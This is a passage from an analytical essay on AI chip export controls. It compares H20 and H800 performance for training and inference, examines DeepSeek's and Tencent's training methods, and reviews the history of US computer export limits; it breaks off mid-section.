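Reinforcement learning is the kind of post-training that uses scored attempts. The model first writes these attempts, called rollouts, one token at a time. The training software then processes them in bulk and updates the weights. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes the first stage as limited mainly by memory bandwidth and the second as limited by arithmetic speed.

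Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. But if the chip reaches 10% of its peak speed during generation and 35% during training, generation takes slightly longer (2 ÷ 0.10 = 20, compared with 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17).

Published measurements vary with the task. *EfficientRollout* (2026) calls rollouts the main bottleneck in this kind of training, while *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a weight update usually takes about as long as the rollout before it. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed a model learning software engineering on 32 H800s. Generating text took 54% of each step, updating the weights 23% and setting up the test environments 15%.

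Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same. On mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning, the H20s finished the rollouts in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. The H800s were faster in FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, needing as little as 53% of the H20s' time. In that game the model repeatedly processes a growing history, which it can do many tokens at a time.

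The roofline model predicts the direction of both results but overstates the H20's advantage. Six H20s have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of two H800s, so pure token-by-token generation should take them 28% as long. Even the mathematics task probably included work that memory bandwidth doesn't limit. The prediction is closer for a single chip. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts its peak generation speed 20% higher.

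Some models are a bad fit for the H20 even when they generate text. To generate each new token, a model re-reads stored data about all the earlier ones, called the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that Llama 3 70B needs a 43-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. Each user has a separate cache, so serving more users at once doesn't increase the amount of computation per byte read in this step.

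DeepSeek compresses the key-value cache heavily, which reduces memory traffic but adds arithmetic. StepFun calculates that attention in DeepSeek-V3 does 512 operations per byte, compared with 32 in Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. In FP8, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth becomes the limit above 74 operations per byte on the H20 and 591 on the H800. With 8,000 tokens of context, a million tokens from the Qwen model cost at least $0.075 on H20s and $0.143 on H800s. DeepSeek-V3 is instead cheaper on H800s, at $0.068 compared with $0.164 on H20s. *GQLA* (2026) finds the same problem on the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with still faster memory, where attention designed for the H800 leaves much of the memory bandwidth unused.

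A developer with both kinds of chip can give each the work it does best. The two groups of chips don't need a fast connection, because they mainly exchange finished attempts and new weights. Gao and colleagues sent the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another in 9 seconds over a fast network and 30 seconds over an ordinary one. Both times are short compared with the steps in their software engineering test, which averaged six minutes.

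Post-training on H20s alone would still be slow. In the example above, an H800 takes 20 units of time to generate attempts and 17 to train on them, while an H20 would take about 17 and 115. A limit on arithmetic therefore still restricts post-training, but it restricts generating long attempts, the fastest-growing part of that work, much less than it restricts pretraining.

### What slower links do

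No single chip can hold a large model and train it in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips. The four main ways of doing this each depend differently on the links between them. H800s in the same server communicate through NVLink at 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s for H100s. In DeepSeek's cluster, each chip's network card carried 50 GB/s between servers.

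**Data parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. At the end of each step, the chips average their gradients. For a 12-billion-parameter model with BF16 gradients, each chip sends about 48 gigabytes, half to add up the gradients and half to distribute the result. That takes about a second at 50 GB/s, but the chips can send the gradients of one layer while calculating those of another. In a large cluster, most of this traffic depends on the network between servers, so slower NVLink does little harm.

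**Tensor parallelism** divides each matrix among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results before the model can go on. If two chips split a matrix by its inputs, the exchange takes less time than the arithmetic only if

number of inputs > 2 × throughput ÷ link speed

This follows from an example in How To Scale Your Model. The matrix needs about 4,400 inputs with an H100's links and about 9,900 with an H800's. DeepSeek-V3's layers work with 7,168 numbers per token, enough for the H100 but not for the H800. Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training, citing the limited NVLink bandwidth.

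**Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips, so only the activations at the boundaries travel between them. For 4,096 tokens that is 59 megabytes, which a network card can send in about a millisecond. Chips holding later layers sit idle at the start of a step, and those holding earlier layers sit idle at the end. DeepSeek used 16 stages, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Zhao and colleagues measured 2 seconds of idle time in a 20-second step.

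**Expert parallelism** is used for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts spread over eight servers and uses 8 of them for each token, so in the worst case a token would cross the network eight times. Zhao and colleagues limited each token to experts on four servers. They sent one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink carried it to the right chips inside. Managing this traffic took up to 20 of the H800's 132 multiprocessors (15%).

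NVLink on the H800 is less than half as fast as on the H100, but DeepSeek's training did not take twice as long. To compensate for the slower links, DeepSeek did extra engineering work, restricted the model's design and gave up the use of some of the chips' arithmetic circuits. Without a matching run on H100s, it's hard to say how much speed it lost in total.

Slow links can do more damage when a mixture-of-experts model generates text, because each new token has to pass through every layer and be sent to its experts along the way. Zhao and colleagues calculated that communication over 50 GB/s network cards would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With 900 GB/s links between 72 chips, as in Nvidia's GB200 system, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Industry experts told IFP that, for large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, H200s in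 ordinary eight-chip servers give 2.5 to 5 times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's newer systems.

### Why more chips don't fully compensate

Adding chips makes up for slow arithmetic better than it makes up for slow links. *GPUs for LLMs*, a reader's worked answers to the DeepMind textbook's exercises, splits a batch of 4 million tokens across 4,096 H100s. Each chip gets 976 tokens per step but would need 2,475 to stay busy while the gradients travel between servers. If a developer replaced the H100s with 6.7 times as many H20s on equally fast links, each H20 would get only 146 tokens. It would also need only 370, because it takes longer to process each token, so either chip would get about 39% of the tokens it needs.

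A developer can't overcome slow links by adding chips. With more chips, each one processes fewer tokens, but the gradients to exchange are as large as before, so the chips finish their arithmetic sooner and spend longer waiting for the exchange.

Larger batches would give every chip more work, but they help only up to a point. The random noise in a gradient shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, and once the noise is small, doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of updates the model needs. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, DeepSeek-V3 would go through about 235,000 updates, which have to happen one after another, each on 63 million tokens.

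This becomes a problem in very large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, as the largest system of March 2025. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, 13 of its chips would have to share each text of 4,096 tokens. In an equally fast cluster of H20s, 87 chips would have to share each text. Splitting the work among that many chips requires more of the kinds of parallelism that need fast links.

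Larger clusters also fail more often. Suppose a chip breaks down once every 50,000 hours, and each breakdown stops the whole cluster for half an hour. The 1,830 H800s in the 60-day example would stop about every 27 hours and lose 2% of their time, while the 12,200 H20s would stop about every four hours and lose 12%. Developers can reduce the loss with spare servers and more frequent backups. Zhao and colleagues worry more about unnoticed errors, which can spread through a long run and damage the model.

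The network gets more expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a simple two-layer network costs $4,390 per chip but connects only 2,048 chips, while a three-layer network costs $7,500 per chip and connects up to 65,536. The network would cost about $8 million for the H800s and $92 million for the H20s. DeepSeek's own design, which connects up to 16,384 chips at the lower price per chip, would cut the H20 network's cost to $54 million.

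Matching the largest training clusters with H20s would take much more power and money. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and its hardware cost $7 billion. Matching its arithmetic performance would take 1.3 million H20s. These would need about 1.3 gigawatts at the server power assumed above, and the chips alone would cost $15 billion at IFP's price of $11,500 each. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on the largest clusters everywhere. China may be able to handle this constraint more easily than most countries, since it generates at least as much electricity as the US, according to McGuire.

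The number of chips could be a harder limit. IFP estimates that Nvidia had made about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. A single H20 cluster as fast as Colossus would have used more than 90% of them.

### The cost of one model and a country's total compute

A limit on chips can therefore make a particular model more expensive to train without making it impossible. A company that wants a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 can pay $14 million instead of $5 million, or wait longer. But if the country can't get more chips, the extra chip-hours have to be taken from other uses of the chips it has.

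A country with 100,000 AI chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for 332 pretraining runs of this size on H800s or 50 on H20s. Its developers also need chips for the experiments before a run, failed attempts, post-training and serving users.

Serving users can by itself take more computing than training. Generating 44 trillion tokens with this model takes as many operations as pretraining it. A service with 100 million users who each receive 5,000 tokens a day would generate that many in about three months, and it would use the arithmetic circuits less efficiently than pretraining does. H20s suit some of this work well, so a country that relied on them would lose less of its capacity to serve users than of its capacity to train models.

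National totals of AI computing power are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. In December 2025, IFP forecast that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China. It expected unrestricted H200 sales to cut that to less than 7 times as much, but H200 deliveries have been small.

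Restrictions that at first only make training more expensive can eventually limit how large a training run can be. McGuire estimates that the largest runs have grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3 would use 2% of the yearly capacity of 100,000 H20s. If a country had only those chips and its runs grew at that rate, it would need 8% of that capacity for the next year's run, 35% for the second year's, and about one and a half times the full capacity for the third year's.

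## What have Chinese developers built with limited chips?

DeepSeek-V3 shows what a skilled team could do with the H800, the chip Nvidia had slowed for China. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 of these chips. In DeepSeek's tests, it beat every other model with downloadable weights and performed about as well as the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the following totals:

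| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

Pretraining took 54 days. The $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, when many commentators compared it with the budgets of American AI companies, but it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek explicitly excluded its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, and the figure also omits salaries. Post-training was so cheap partly because V3 learned to reason from another DeepSeek model, one of the R1 series, whose training cost isn't in the table.

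The rental price also excludes the up-front cost of buying the hardware. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of this size costs $4,390 per chip, which would come to about $9 million. The chips would cost about $60 million more at $30,000 each, a rough price for this class of chip. So $5.6 million is the cost of repeating the run on rented chips, for someone who already knew exactly what to do.

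DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In response to the 2022 rule, Nvidia gave the H800 slower links between chips than the H100 but kept the H100's full matrix speed. V3 is therefore evidence of what developers can build under that rule, but much weaker evidence of what they can build under the later limits on arithmetic.

### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on several servers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which lets the chips do both at once. It splits each batch into small pieces and pairs the forward pass of one piece with the backward pass of another. While a chip calculates for one piece, it sends or receives data for the other.

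DualPipe also reduces the time that chips in a pipeline sit idle, by feeding in pieces from both ends. With *p* pipeline stages, the idle time per step is

ordinary schedule: (*p* − 1) × (*F* + *B*)

DualPipe: (*p*/2 − 1) × (*C* + *B* − 3*W*)

*F* and *B* are the times for a forward and a backward pass, *W* is the part of the backward pass that computes the weight gradients, and *C* is the time for a paired forward and backward pass. If *F* is 1, *B* is 2, *W* is 1 and *C* is 3, the idle time with DeepSeek's 16 stages falls from 45 units to 14, but each chip has to store two copies of its share of the parameters.

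DeepSeek combined DualPipe with several other methods, each of which has its own price:

| Method | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A fast network card for every chip | More capacity between servers | Extra hardware |
| No tensor parallelism | Avoids the traffic that most needs fast NVLink | Less memory to spare, so chips recalculate some activations |
| At most four servers per token | At most four copies of a token cross the network, not eight | Less freedom in choosing experts |
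| Sending tokens to experts in FP8 | Half as much data as in BF16 | Rounding errors (the results return in BF16) |
| Custom communication code | Uses nearly all the speed of both kinds of link | Up to 15% of the chip's multiprocessors, and difficult low-level programming |

The four-server limit suits the relative speeds of the two kinds of link. In practice, NVLink on the H800 carried about 160 GB/s in each direction, 3.2 times as much as a network card. In the time a token takes to reach a server, NVLink can therefore pass it to 3.2 experts there. That allows about 13 experts across four servers, more than the 8 that V3 uses.

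DeepSeek also tried to shrink the traffic with its own number format, LogFMT, which stores the logarithm of each number. The 8-bit version was more accurate than either kind of FP8 in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. But the H800 has no circuits for converting to and from LogFMT. Zhao and colleagues found that conversion could add 50% to 100% to the work of communication, so DeepSeek dropped the format.

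### FP8 on the H800

Nvidia left the H800's FP8 circuits at full speed, and DeepSeek's V3 was the first very large open-weight model trained in FP8. DeepSeek used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications in most linear layers. It kept higher-precision formats for attention, expert selection, and the model's first and last steps.

DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale factor to limit the rounding errors caused by outliers. The H800's FP8 circuits also keep only about 14 bits when they add up products. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore had the chip's ordinary cores add up the partial sums in FP32 after every 128 products.

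Before the main run, DeepSeek tested its FP8 method on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. In training runs of roughly a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a BF16 run, a difference within the range of random variation. The method would work just as well on an H100, so it saved DeepSeek computing power but gave it no advantage over developers with better chips.

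### Hunyuan-Large and the case that limits are futile

A month before V3 came out, the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters for each token. The model's download page, *Hunyuan Large*, lists a score of 88.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 85.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 69.8 on the MATH test, compared with Llama's 53.8. Llama was slightly ahead on MMLU-Pro. Tencent trained the model on about 7 trillion tokens, which by the six-operations rule takes 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of what Meta used for Llama.

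Gupta and colleagues based their case against hardware controls on this model. They argue that Tencent trained it on H20s, which it could buy legally, and made up for the weak chips with better software, including a mixture-of-experts design, BF16 arithmetic and tools that split a model across many chips. They also argue that Chinese companies get restricted chips anyway. They want the US government to identify dangerous uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and then train models on limited hardware to find out what a rival could achieve, instead of repeatedly lowering the chip thresholds.

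The evidence that Tencent trained its model on H20s is weak. Gupta and colleagues say that the README file published with the model's code states this explicitly. However, a November 2024 copy of the file on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, mentions the H20 for fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) and for running the model, not for the original training. Tencent advises users to fine-tune the whole model on at least 32 H20s, and to run it in BF16 on 16 H20s or H800s. In the smallest fine-tuning setup, eight H20s handle at most about 470 tokens per second, roughly a tenth of what their arithmetic circuits allow, which is too inefficient for pretraining a large model.

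Gupta and colleagues also searched the published code for evidence of which chips were used. It uses Nvidia's communication library, BF16 and direct transfers between chips in different servers, which together point to Nvidia data-centre chips of the A100's generation or later. They acknowledge that the code can't narrow this down further, since the H20 fits but so do the A100, A800, H100 and H800.

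Tencent could have used H20s. At 35% of peak speed, the run would take 11.7 million H20 chip-hours, or about 8,100 chips for 60 days. At $0.80 per chip-hour, it would cost $9.4 million, which is little for Tencent. About 1,200 H800s could have done the same run in the same time. So even if Gupta and colleagues are right about the chips, Tencent's model shows only that a rich company could pay the extra cost.

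Their claim that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance greatly understates the H20's disadvantage in pretraining. The claim is based on an article whose headline puts the H20 28% below the H100, but pretraining depends most on arithmetic throughput, and the H20 has only 15% of the H100's.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the H20's larger memory gives Chinese developers an advantage, because memory limits the size of the models they can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, Hunyuan-Large needs 6.2 terabytes for its weights, gradients and running averages, which would fill the memory of 65 H20s or 78 H100s. The H20's larger memory therefore saves 13 chips, but developers need thousands more chips to make up for its slow arithmetic.

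The evidence of access to restricted chips is better but small in scale. Tencent trained an image generator on A100s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2022. A project that appears to be linked to Tencent used eight H100s, which fill one server. This evidence is also hard to reconcile with the argument that software makes up for weak chips, because Chinese companies would then have little reason to go to such trouble to get strong ones.

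### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model family in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule, about three times as many as V3. That is just below the range Nvidia gave for frontier models in 2025, which was tens to hundreds of yottaflops (one yottaflop is 10²⁴ operations). Pretraining would take 7.9 million H800 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. The old cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed more than five months for V4-Pro alone, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones.

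DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used to train V4. The introduction to the V3 report has a table of chip-hours and costs, but the introduction to the V4 report does not. DeepSeek does say that it tested its communication method for mixture-of-experts models on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and that the method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei says its processors were used for part of the training, but the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. Other developers have since post-trained V4 models on Ascend chips, as *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes.

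DeepSeek is more open about number formats. It based V4's training on V3's FP8 system and added FP4 only in post-training. During post-training, the software rounds the experts' weights to FP4, then converts them back to FP8 for the multiplications, so that the model adapts to coarser weights. Converting back loses nothing because FP8 has two more exponent bits, which give it enough range to include the scale factors. For example, the FP4 value 1.5 with a scale factor of 1/8 becomes 0.1875, which FP8 can store exactly.

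FP4 mainly saves memory in V4-Pro. If nearly all of the model's parameters are in FP4, they take up about 850 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 in FP8, and fit in one eight-H200 server instead of two servers. FP4 doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because today's chips multiply FP4 by FP8 at the same speed as FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek expects that future chips could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently.

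One part of V4's attention runs entirely in FP4, a format the H800 and H20 have no circuits for. This is poor evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on newer chips, because it publishes its models for anyone to run, including people who can buy chips with FP4 circuits, such as the B300.

V4 depends less on fast links than V3 did. DeepSeek dropped the rule that a token may visit only four servers, and its software now works on one group of experts while data for the next group is still arriving. In V4-Pro, each expert does 6,144 operations for every byte the chips have to send. Communication therefore causes no delay as long as

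throughput ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

An H800 running FP8 at its peak would need links of 322 GB/s to meet this condition, but an H20 would need only 48 GB/s, about the speed of an ordinary network card. A chip with slow arithmetic needs only slow links, so limiting both adds little to limiting arithmetic alone. DeepSeek advises chip makers that increasing link speed beyond the balance point brings diminishing returns.

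### Who gains from better methods?

DeepSeek and Tencent published most of the methods described here, so American companies can use them too. This is the main reply to the argument that export limits are futile. If a developer with 100,000 chips and another with 10,000 of the same kind both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, they will have the equivalent of 200,000 and 20,000 chips. The ratio is still ten to one, and the absolute gap has doubled.

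Comparing DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash shows what extra computing power adds when the methods are similar. The two models share their main design features and most of their training data, but training Pro took almost four times as many operations. The table compares them with the previous model, V3.2, all before post-training.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
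| Recall of facts (FACTS Parametric) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Long texts (LongBench-V2) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Flash beats V3.2 on most tests with about a third of the active parameters, which supports Gupta and colleagues' point about efficiency. But Pro beats Flash on nearly all of them, with the widest gap in factual recall. When it runs longer before answering, the finished Flash model comes close to Pro in reasoning but still trails on the hardest tool-use tasks.

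Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that more efficient methods let the leaders reach new capabilities first, but also let more developers reach any given capability later. Efficiency therefore doesn't defeat the limits if a government's aim is to stay ahead, but the reply is weaker if the aim is to keep a rival from gaining a particular capability, for instance in cyberattacks, because efficiency shortens the delay that the limits can cause.

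A developer also gains more if it keeps its methods secret. This probably favours the United States at present, because the leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, while DeepSeek publishes a great deal.

### What developers say about shortages

Chinese developers have complained for years about a lack of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues blamed policy and regulatory constraints for the small size of the V3 cluster.

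When DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, the company temporarily stopped selling API credit because it was short of servers. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The company planned to fix this with a larger pretraining run, which appears to have worked, based on V4-Pro's scores for factual recall.

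Other companies say that research and customers compete for their computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI put huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation, while his team was short of it and used most of what it had to meet existing commitments. He estimated that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. The same month Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, rationed new subscriptions to its coding service because demand had outgrown its computing capacity.

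When DeepSeek tested V4 against competitors' models, it left some results for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because their servers were too busy to answer. It also gave up on testing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on very long texts because that service failed to respond to many of its requests. American companies run short of chips too, even though they are free to order the best ones, so busy servers don't prove that export limits are working.

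The people who made these statements have interests that could shape what they say. A developer can blame a weak model on a lack of chips, and a company that hopes to buy Nvidia chips has reason to stress how much it needs them. Still, Lin's account is consistent with a limited national supply, since chips being used to serve users aren't available for training.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

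In its V4 report, DeepSeek compared test scores and estimated that V4-Pro was about 3 to 6 months behind the best American models in reasoning. V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in late 2025, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026. In DeepSeek's internal tests of work with tools, it ranked between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were seven and five months old when V4 appeared.

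The gap varies widely from test to test. The next table compares V4-Pro with whichever of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest.

| Test | V4-Pro | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | 57.9 | 75.6 (Gemini) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90.1 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 37.7 | 44.4 (Gemini) |
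| Hard mathematics (Apex) | 38.3 | 60.9 (Gemini) |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 (GPT) |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE Verified) | 80.6 | 80.8 (Claude) |
| Working in a command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 67.9 | 75.1 (GPT) |

An outside estimate from January 2026 is somewhat higher. The research organisation Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American record. Since 2023 the lag had averaged 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. Epoch averaged results from many developers over three years, while DeepSeek's estimate is for one new model that its own staff tested. American companies have released stronger models since both estimates.

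Both methods also compare only released models, so they exclude any that companies keep for internal use. They may overrate developers who tune their models to well-known tests.

A lag of 3 to 7 months is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. American AI supercomputers had five times the computing power of Chinese ones in March 2025, according to an incomplete dataset compiled by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, as McGuire estimates, they take about 13 months to grow fivefold. This comparison is crude, because a country doesn't put all its chips into one model, but it suggests that something besides computing power helps Chinese developers keep up.

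### Why the gap is no larger, and why it remains

Chips bought before export rules restricted them partly explain these results. DeepSeek's parent company had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s by the time the United States restricted them, and the H800s used for V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. V3 and the early R1 models therefore owe a good deal to the first rule's gaps and timing. This advantage shrinks as the chips age and American developers move to faster ones.

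Smuggled and rented chips are harder to assess because companies have strong reasons to hide smuggling and little reason to publicize rentals. Unless DeepSeek reveals which chips it trained V4 on, outsiders can't tell how much of the model's performance comes from efficient methods and how much from restricted hardware. This uncertainty also weakens the claim that V4 proves the limits have failed.

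Chinese developers may also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 on answers from R1, and to combine the skills of more than ten of its own specialised models in V4. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

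Distillation can't replace pretraining. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The answers from these exchanges are much more valuable in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model how to approach a problem. They would also save the chip-hours a developer would otherwise use to find good answers by trial and error. Distillation would therefore help explain why Chinese models do well in reasoning and programming but are further behind the best model in factual recall.

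Skill matters too. DualPipe and the FP8 method required engineers who understood the H800 in great detail, and who would have been no less capable with better chips. Followers also have an easier task than leaders, because they already know that a goal is achievable and often know roughly how to achieve it.

The limited supply of good chips explains the remaining gap better than a lack of money does, at least for the largest companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were able to order more than $35 billion worth of weaker Nvidia cards in 2026. The United States is no longer the only government that restricts the supply of good chips. Part of the shortage was Beijing's choice, since about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval in November 2026.

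## Did substitutes defeat earlier limits on computers?

China's shortage of good chips would end if its companies could get comparable chips that the United States doesn't control. Officials call this problem foreign availability. US export law has dealt with it since the Cold War, and it came up repeatedly when the United States limited exports of whole computers.

### Foreign availability in US law

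In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress found that foreign supply to controlled countries was "a fundamental concern" that the government should eliminate through negotiation (United States Code, *Section 2401*). After amendments in 1988, the United States could maintain unilateral national security controls only on items that were not available from foreign sources, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

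Congress repealed most of the act in 2018 and replaced it with a less strict law. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign availability and "a mechanism to address that disparity", but doesn't require it to drop the control. Congress also acknowledged that unilateral controls on widely available goods generally work less well.

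The process itself, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, still cites the 1979 act. An item has to meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning for a controlled country such as China |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction |
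| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to meet the country's military needs |
| Comparable quality | The item is similar in function, technology, performance, maintainability and service life |

A company can request an assessment at any time, but if it wants a refused licence approved, it must ask within 90 days of the refusal. It might submit a foreign maker's catalogue, sales receipts or a sample of the product. The Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. If the item meets all four criteria, the Secretary removes the licence requirement or approves the refused licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to.

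The President can override the finding for six months, and for up to twelve more if talks to end the foreign supply are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control. This procedure suits cases where the supplier is in a friendly third country. If China makes the item itself, the United States would have to persuade China to stop supplying its own companies.

Nvidia probably couldn't use the foreign availability procedure to get the AI chip limits lifted. The procedure covers only items that BIS controls for national security reasons, and in 2022 BIS controlled AI chips on regional stability grounds instead. Foreign availability therefore matters for AI chips mainly as a practical test of whether the limits still achieve anything.

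### Limits that followed the market

In the 1990s, the Commerce Department scored computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a set score. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit rose for countries such as China and Russia:

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
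| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) |
| 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military users) |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in ten years, and each increase kept pace with the processors on sale. In 2000, officials expected eight-processor computers with a score of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop computer scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

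Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected to how officials justified raising the limits. Officials called the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO found that no law or regulation defined either term. For the 2000 increase, officials were supposed to report every military use of computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 such uses in a government-sponsored study, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report to Congress covered only 22. The increases therefore show that officials thought they could no longer control these computers, but they don't show that the computers had become harmless.

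### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

GAO's larger criticism was that the limit applied to single computers, while buyers could connect many weaker ones into a cluster. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set a year later. One of the clusters GAO cited was at a research centre in India, which then faced the same limit as China. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

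Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between machines by hand.

Reviewers disagreed about what should replace the limits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wanted to abolish them because no measure of a single machine could capture what a network of machines could do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered controls on software more reliable. Another proposal was to restrict the fast connections between computers, but industry told GAO that only the most advanced ones were controllable. (BIS returned to this idea in 2022, when its first AI chip rule covered only chips with fast links.)

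Most of the processors in the clusters came from American companies such as Intel, which could sell them freely because each one was below the limit, so the clusters weren't foreign substitutes in the legal sense. The experience with MTOPS limits is therefore weak evidence on whether a country can replace chips it can't buy. It is a closer precedent for Chinese companies' purchases of H20s and gaming cards, because using more chips can also make up for a limit on each one.

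### The 2006 change to 64-bit arithmetic

The MTOPS formula also gave too much credit for short numbers. It counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one, but a processor could often do four of them in the same time, which doubled its score. By the 2000s even cheap processors had circuits for such operations, mainly to handle sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) therefore dropped short numbers altogether. The new measure, in weighted teraflops, was

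adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

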